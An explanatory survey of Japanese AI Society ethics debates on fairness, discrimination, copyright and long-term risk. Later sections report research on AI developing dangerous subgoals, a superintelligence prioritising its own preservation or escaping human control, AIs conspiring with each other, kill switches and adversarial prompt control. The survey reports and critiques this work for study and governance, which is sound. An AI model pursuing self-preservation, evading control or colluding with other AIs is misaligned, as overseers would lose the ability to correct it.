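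Kamishima (2026) took a firmer position on privacy in *Impossibility between Fairness Criteria in Machine Learning*, slides for a talk in Seoul outside the JSAI conference. He argued that hiding the sensitive attribute can satisfy only "fairness through unawareness", the criterion that the bank in the example meets. Every other criterion he discussed requires someone to collect the attribute. He also argued that unawareness and equal approval rates are incompatible unless the other data are unrelated to the sensitive attribute or the decisions are no better than random guesses. This is slightly too strong, because a bank could meet both criteria by using only facts about applicants that are unrelated to their group. In practice, such facts may be scarce or of little use for predicting repayment.

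Kamishima thought the EU had resolved its conflict between privacy and fairness, because its AI Act lets developers process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. He criticised Japan's guidelines for AI businesses, which warn that removing race or sex from the data may not remove bias, because related data may reveal them. He read this warning as a request for equal outcomes without access to the data needed to measure them. The passage he quoted only lists possible biases and does not call for equal outcomes, but a company that takes the warning seriously would still need the data.

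### Papers on discrimination and company practice

A year after the Niigata sessions, an organized session at the online conference of June 2020 examined discrimination through philosophy and case studies. JSAI's *OS-13 (1)* (2020) lists its organizers as Shin-ichi Fukuzumi of RIKEN, Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo and Yuma Matsuda, from a company.

Maeda (2020), in *Can AI Discriminate in a Morally Bad Way?*, examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Maeda argued that AI guidelines condemn discrimination without explaining what it is or why it is bad, and that existing theories fit AI poorly because they assume a responsible individual does the discriminating. In a 2021 journal article on the same case, Maeda aimed to show that an algorithm can discriminate in a way similar to people by applying a normative theory of discrimination,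 which explains what makes some differences in treatment wrong.

Statistics alone cannot settle the COMPAS dispute, as a second example shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group would reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, a tool flags 80% of those who would reoffend and 20% of those who would not. It flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 would reoffend, and 32 in the second, of whom 16 would. The error rates are equal, but a flag is right 80% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second. Much of the argument over COMPAS has been about which of these figures should be equal. Maeda addresses the prior question of why a difference would wrong anyone. This approach also challenges the 2019 engineers' reliance on law, since a practice can be legal and still discriminate wrongly.

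In the same session, Ishikawa, Mizukami and colleagues (2020) compared cases to sort the issues that AI products raise, in *An Attempt to Categorize Ethical and Social Issues of AI*. They wanted to help developers recognise risks before a product reaches the public. They thought this was difficult because nobody can foresee all of a product's effects, and because the conclusions depend heavily on the assessor's ethical and social insight. Shared categories could reduce that dependence, but categories drawn from past cases may miss new kinds of harm.

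Ishikawa, Ito and colleagues returned to that weakness two years later in *To what extent can the conceptual framework of applied ethics predict...* (2022). They noted that unprecedented products leave no data to learn from, and asked whether existing theories in applied ethics could fill the gap. The lead author worked at the technology company NEC in 2020, so this was partly an attempt by industry to find an early-warning method it could use.

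JSAI's programme for 9 June 2026 lists a survey by Kumiko Komatsu and three colleagues at Keio University on major Japanese companies' public disclosure of their AI ethics policies. Such a survey can show whether companies have made commitments that outsiders could hold them to, but not whether they keep them. This limit matters because Ema warned in 2019 about organisations that value fairness in principle but are unfair in structure.

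In the same session, Nobuhiro Yamaguchi of the company Recruit presented an audit of occupational bias in financial language models. The audit applied linear probing to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text. In linear probing, a researcher trains a simple classifier on the embeddings to see whether it can recover a particular fact, such as a person's occupation. If it can, deleting the occupation from a loan application may not remove its influence, just as hiding the applicant's group did not help in the example of the two wards. But a successful probe shows only that the embeddings contain the information, so researchers need further tests to show that it changes decisions.

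Masahiro Kaneko and three co-authors presented a method based on local laws and regulations for evaluating social bias. This is close to the division of labour that the engineers described in 2019, in which the law sets the standard and engineers measure against it. JSAI's public programme lists only titles and authors for the three papers, not their sample sizes or results.

### Creativity and copyright

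The Ethics Committee chose another broad theme for the 2021 conference, "The Form of AI That Society Wants", according to JSAI's list of notices. Its 2022 panel, "Creativity by AI, and Copyright", had a narrower subject. The panel took place in Kyoto on 14 June, and anyone could watch it online.

The committee wrote in its announcement (JSAI, 2022) that people had at first stressed threats such as the singularity, or runaway progress in AI, but now understood the technology's value and limits more accurately. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion reached the public later that year, and the Society issued its message on large generative models in April 2023. The committee chose a timely subject, but it was too early to be confident that people understood the technology's limits.

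Takeda moderated again. The speakers were Hitoshi Matsubara of the University of Tokyo, Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University, Masatoshi Hamanaka of RIKEN, Youichiro Miyake of the game publisher Square Enix, and Kensaku Fukui, a lawyer. Each had about ten minutes before the discussion. The line-up was weighted towards people who build AI and included no independent artist or writer. Miyake came closest to representing copyright holders. The committee posted a report a week later, but its notices give only the theme and the line-up, not where the speakers disagreed.

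The title raises two legal questions: whether anyone owns what an AI produces, and whether making it infringes someone else's copyright. The second question arises at several stages. In slides from January 2024, the lawyer Yamazaki explained that a developer copies works when building a training dataset, and may also transfer or transmit them when passing the dataset to another company. A business that later fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a specific purpose) copies the works in its own dataset, so several companies may have copied a picture before any user types a prompt.

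Japanese law already permitted much of this copying when the panel met. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to use works without permission for purposes such as data analysis, where the aim is not to enjoy the work itself. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests. Developers therefore have wide freedom to train models, but artists whose style a model can imitate have a strong interest in what counts as unreasonable harm.

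The usual test for infringement applies to AI output. Momii, head of the copyright division at Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, explained the test in October 2023. A new work infringes only if it is identical or similar to an existing work, its maker relied on that work, and neither permission nor a legal exception covers the use. A person who happens to draw a similar picture without having seen the original does not infringe.

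Reliance is the harder condition to apply to AI, because a user may never have seen a picture that the model was trained on. In March 2024, a government copyright subcommittee advised that reliance can normally be presumed if the training data included the work. A user could then infringe copyright without knowing it. On ownership, the subcommittee thought that copyright depends on how much a person contributed creatively, for example through detailed instructions. Its guidance does not bind the courts.

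Developers can reduce the risk of copyright infringement by removing works from the training data or blocking output that resembles them too closely. But they need a legal standard for how much resemblance is allowed, much as engineers who measure fairness need someone to decide which attributes to consider.

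## Autonomous machines and long-term risk

According to JSAI, Takeda based his 2015 call for an ethics of designers on a forecast that AI would be unable to design itself for about 20 years.

The forecast runs until about 2035, which may be too long. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. This complicates Takeda's argument, even though AI does not yet design itself without people, because the people in charge may not have written or fully understood the parts they approve. They still decide whether to use those parts, so they have duties even when they are no longer designers in the ordinary sense.

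Researchers already disagreed about the pace of AI development in 2017. That spring, Ema and Nagakura ran workshops in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo on IEEE's draft principles. The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017) lists anonymous comments from the 44 participants. An information scientist described four stages of AI: people write the program, the system learns from data, it keeps rebuilding its own parameters in response to its surroundings, and it makes copies of itself. The scientist thought AI had just begun to enter the fourth stage. Others felt that any mention of AGI took the discussion away from the AI that industry was using.

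### Article 9 and its critics

The open discussion in Nagoya on 24 May 2017 covered these questions at greater length. After talks by Ema and Matsuo, the organisers played video messages from John Havens, who directed IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute. Danit Gal, chair of the IEEE initiative's outreach committee, then joined nine Japanese speakers on the panel. The fullest account is JSAI's Japanese-language report, *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会」* (2017).

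Much of the debate concerned Article 9 of the Ethical Guidelines, which requires an AI to follow the same rules as JSAI members before it can be admitted to society. Matsuo explained that the article applied to a hypothetical advanced AI, not to existing technology. If such an AI built another AI, the new one would also have to comply. Article 9 therefore covers the case that Takeda had set aside in 2015.

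Gal praised the Society for holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, but had three objections. She doubted that people could reproduce their own intelligence, or should try, because they do not understand it well. She also saw a double standard in expecting machines to be as responsible as humans when no machine can yet bear responsibility and people supply the data and algorithms behind its decisions. Her third objection was that the Guidelines did not settle whether AI would be people's equal, servant or superior. An AI that belonged to society would need duties, and she later asked whether it would also have rights.

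The committee members defended the article in different ways:

- Matsuo said that Japanese culture had long imagined people living alongside robots, as in the comic *Astro Boy*, and that Japan had the most industrial robots per head in the world. He wanted the article to make readers ask whether an AI could follow ethical guidelines at all, and so become curious about the technology and about ethics.
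- Nishida, who had pushed for the article, gave a practical reason. AI would soon make decisions affecting people's lives and property, for example in driving and financial trading, but law and custom had developed to govern relations between humans. Giving AI a social or legal status, somewhat like a company's, would let society apply that experience.
- Hase thought people had no standard more ethical than their own to set for AI. If AI became more ethical than humans, or could avoid serious errors in human thinking, the committee might rewrite the article.
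- Hori said the committee took no position on whether AI was equal to people. Society as a whole would have to decide.

Nishida's defence is the strongest because it identifies a problem the article might help solve. But a company has assets and directors, so a victim can claim damages and a court can hold someone to account. An AI with legal status but no money or responsible owner would leave the victim worse off. Matsuo's defence suits a discussion paper better than a set of guidelines. The number of factory robots is also little evidence of whether a machine can behave ethically.

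None of the answers fully dealt with Gal's double standard. Hase came closest when he later said that an AI would have to communicate and account for its actions before it could have the same rights as people. This is a useful test for admission to society, but it does not determine who pays when an AI that passes it causes harm.

### Autonomy and the duty to build carefully

Gal also asked the engineers whether they should build a technology just because they could. Kurihara replied that engineers could not say they would refuse, but had to do the work properly. He distinguished autonomous AI from AI as a tool, the only kind that existed at the time. He said a tool is good or bad depending on its user, but an autonomous machine with a broad instruction, such as keeping its owner comfortable, might carry it out in ways nobody expected, and misuse of it could do more damage.

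Hattori also thought engineers would build what was possible, because most believe their work improves society. Takeda agreed that they would build it, but said Kurihara's answer was probably an excuse, since nobody knows in advance whether a new technology will make things better. He suggested that the next generation of AI researchers might have to identify and assess the social risks of their own results, a more definite duty than anything he had proposed in 2015.

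Yamakawa gave the most detailed account of how an AI could depart from its designers' intentions. He compared such an AI to a subordinate who thinks independently, and who is more useful than one who only follows orders but may do things the boss never asked for. In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions bring reward, and it can come to value what was at first only a means to an end, as a child learns to value money. A highly autonomous AI could therefore develop new goals through experience, even if people set its main goal.

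He proposed several layers of protection. Engineers would install kill switches that respond when the system deviates from its task. They would also detect dangerous subgoals and find ways to stop them from forming. He thought preventing these subgoals led back to Article 9 and the problem of giving AI something like human ethics. He thought AI development was almost impossible to stop, because profits from AI pay for more of it.

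In the Japanese report, Yamakawa distinguished generality from autonomy. He expected that generality, the ability to acquire many different skills, would mostly enlarge the effects that specialised AI was already having. He thought the new danger came from autonomy, although an AI would need generality to use its autonomy safely. JSAI's English summary instead attributes to unnamed panelists the view that generality means autonomy.

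Nishida objected to treating autonomy as bad in itself. He argued that a person might use an AI tool unethically, but an autonomous partner might talk them out of it. He was willing to bet on this, and thought an AI partner should have freedom of expression because it might have better ideas than people. His reasoning supports letting an AI disagree with its user, but not letting it act on the disagreement.

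On weapons, Gal said that autonomous systems were already in use and that she had worked on developing them during her military service in Israel. She thought a ban was easy to demand but some countries would carry on regardless. Hori said he would never do military research himself, but that any technology, even a program that plays shogi (Japanese chess), could have military uses. Matsuo closed by calling for deeper discussion of security and autonomy, and the committee held its session on autonomous weapons the following year.

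### Yamakawa and machines with their own ethics

Article 9 would require AI to follow rules that people wrote. Yamakawa later explored the more radical idea that AIs might develop their own ethics. In 2015 he wanted some limits on how people use AI. By 2017 he also worried about goals AI might set itself, and relied mainly on technical controls. By 2024 he was asking what people could do if those controls failed.

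In *Strategic Approaches to Guiding Superintelligence Ethics*, Yamakawa and Hayashi (2024) considered whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could develop a benevolent ethic towards life on Earth after leaving human control. They thought existing alignment methods were limited because these methods impose human intentions and values. Their alternative, "superintelligent ethics induction", aims to make the AI more likely to form good values by itself.

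Two papers written for the Society's study group on AGI, outside the conference, provide background on superintelligence. In *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024) warned that a superintelligence might put its own preservation above human values. They proposed a field of research on how people could survive and live well even if they could not control it. In *Possibility of Superintelligence possessing Universal Altruism*, Yamakawa (2024) discussed an ethic that values all sentient beings, whether or not they are useful to the AI. Yamakawa acknowledged that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis poses a serious difficulty. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which would mean that greater intelligence alone does not make an AI kind.

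In August 2025 Yamakawa moderated a panel held by the study group, SIG-AGI, at Hokkaido University. He said that humanity's ability to control AI from a superior position was limited, and that a society of diverse intelligences would have to replace competition with symbiosis. He also said that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek survival, energy and knowledge, because these help with almost any goal.

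In 2017 Yamakawa wanted to detect and suppress dangerous subgoals, but in 2025 he thought that similar subgoals might give AIs a common motive to avoid catastrophe. However, an AI that wants to survive has no reason to protect people unless it needs or values them. Yamakawa suggested that an intelligent AI might still preserve many forms of life, since nobody can predict the future and their abilities could become useful. He admitted it was unclear how far an AI would follow this reasoning. It might also keep only a small human population, which would preserve diversity without protecting most people.

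The best argument for this approach is that people may be unable to judge the work of an AI much more intelligent than they are, so an AI that behaves well only under supervision would become dangerous once supervision failed. Values fixed in advance may also suit later generations poorly. However, researchers cannot test the approach on a superintelligence before one exists, and good behaviour in weaker systems may not carry over.

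Yamakawa still saw a role for human control. At the same panel, he expected people to test a new version of an AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and transfer authority to it gradually. He also thought the technical barriers of 2025 gave people time to prepare. AI's growing role in AI research suggests that this time may be shorter than the panel assumed.

His 2026 conference paper, on what he called "Dureon", was more abstract. It dealt with the conditions under which dissipative structures persist (patterns, such as a flame, that last only while energy flows through them). Human survival was already one of his concerns in 2015, but his work had since moved from limits on users to the conditions that allow anything to last.

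### Keeping responsibility with people

In a 2019 paper, Kawashima rejected the idea of machines as moral agents. Kawashima argued that machines lack real autonomy, so blaming them lets people escape a responsibility they should share.

Collective responsibility is a strong answer to Article 9. Even if a self-driving car controls its own braking, people chose its purpose, training data and sensors, and other people sold it and allowed it on the road. After an accident, a court may find that none of them was seriously at fault. Holding them collectively responsible would still give each of them a reason to prevent the next accident, whereas blaming the car would give them little reason to change.

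When everyone shares responsibility, there is a risk that no one will take it. Participants in the 2017 workshops suggested remedies, according to the IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee. One wanted a compensation system that would let people use new technology without fear. Another wanted an investigating body, like those for aircraft accidents, that would look for causes separately from assigning blame. Engineers might then speak more openly about their mistakes.

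Kawashima's argument does not remove the danger Yamakawa described in 2017, because a system can pursue a harmful subgoal whether or not philosophers would call it autonomous. Even if people remain responsible for the harm, they still need a way to prevent it.

### Alignment and governance

Research on alignment and governance addresses that practical question. Its supporters can accept that machines are not responsible and still study how they go wrong. Yamakawa's kill switches and Takeda's risk assessments are examples of this research. Its main advantage is that people can start now, test their methods on existing systems and correct mistakes, without first deciding whether a machine can be a member of society.

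*Automated Crosswalk Toward Greater Interoperability in AI Safety*, a 2026 conference paper on governance by Semitsu, Kiribuchi and colleagues, describes work on automating the comparison of AI safety requirements. These requirements are hard to compare objectively because they appear in policy documents, official statements and benchmarks that take many forms. Most of the team was at Japan's AI Safety Institute. Automated comparison could help a company that operates under several countries' rules, though agreement between documents does not make a system safe.

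Hayato Fujihara of the company Elith and six co-authors studied attempts to control language models through prompts in adversarial conditions. They warn in the title of catastrophic risk and "non-monotonicity", meaning that a stronger intervention does not always produce a better result. If adding safety instructions can make a model behave worse, developers need to test each change.

Alignment and Yamakawa's symbiosis are partly compatible. A government could require strong controls and also pay for research on what to do if those controls fail. The two approaches conflict when advocates of symbiosis treat the loss of control as inevitable, because that could weaken support for keeping control while it is still possible.

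### From the "new ecosystem" to groups of AI agents

The conference's paper sessions, as well as its panels, covered long-term questions. In 2019 Nakagawa, Yamakawa, Ema and seven others organised a session on people and AI as a new ecosystem, part of which appears in JSAI's *人とAIが織りなす新たなエコシステム(2)* (2019). The day before, Nakagawa had remarked that ethics documents were turning from AGI towards fairness. A paper in the session by Etsuko Tane of the University of Tokyo was also close to current policy, dealing with how a society could reach a valid agreement on the use of personal data. Tane's conditions for such an agreement were diverse decision-makers, enough information, a range of options and an open process.

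Yamakawa and Hayashi presented their work on superintelligence in an organized session in 2024, and the session led by a researcher from the AI Alignment Network followed in 2025. In 2026 Hayashi, by then a member of the network, organized OS-49 with four others. It included five papers and a panel discussion on the morning of 9 June.

JSAI scheduled an "AI and Society" session in another room at the same time, so anyone interested in long-term risk had to choose between the two. The session included Yamakawa's paper, another on communication among superintelligences, and one by Rintaro Omura and colleagues comparing how social-contract forms of government affect the survival of "states" made up of language-model agents. Yamakawa also gave the AI Alignment Network as an affiliation, so a small group is responsible for much of this activity.

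Inoue's theoretical paper on communication, *Rebuilding the Tower of Babel*, used category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the relations between them, to look for conditions under which superintelligences could understand one another almost perfectly. The aim was to see how such conditions might help ethical norms emerge. But good communication would also help AIs conspire against people. Yamakawa had raised that danger in 2025, when he predicted that only 10 to 100 AIs would have the authority to make final decisions.

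Two experiments gave more direct evidence about groups of AIs. In *Context-Dependent Parameter Modulation and Phase Transition-like Behavior in Social Learning* (OS-49), Horibe, Abe and colleagues studied agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents repeatedly chose among options with uncertain rewards in a changing environment, and could learn from one another. The researchers estimated the learning parameters that would explain the agents' choices. They found that these parameters varied with context and that behaviour could shift abruptly. If larger systems behave the same way, a safety test in one setting may be a poor guide to behaviour in another.

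In a different session, Kang and Yairi, in *The Impact of Protocol Mechanics and Model Capacity on Emergent Behavior*, had language models negotiate in groups under different voting and turn-taking rules. They compared powerful models with lightweight ones, which agreed too early and made poor decisions. A company that switched its agents to lightweight models to save money could therefore get worse decisions even if it kept the same rules. Both experiments produced results that other researchers can check more easily than predictions about a future AI's ethics, though neither involved superintelligence.

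Interest in the subject remained limited. Another OS-49 paper, Fumito Takahashi's *AI Safety Discussions*, analysed the titles of 1,302 papers published in the Society's journal from 2001 to 2025. Only 14 titles, about 1%, contained terms related to AI safety. Of the five fastest-growing topics, only dialogue systems and recommender systems included any such papers. The true share is probably higher, because a paper can deal with safety without mentioning it in the title. The count also does not cover the conference. Even so, Takahashi judged that AI safety research in Japan was still at an early stage.
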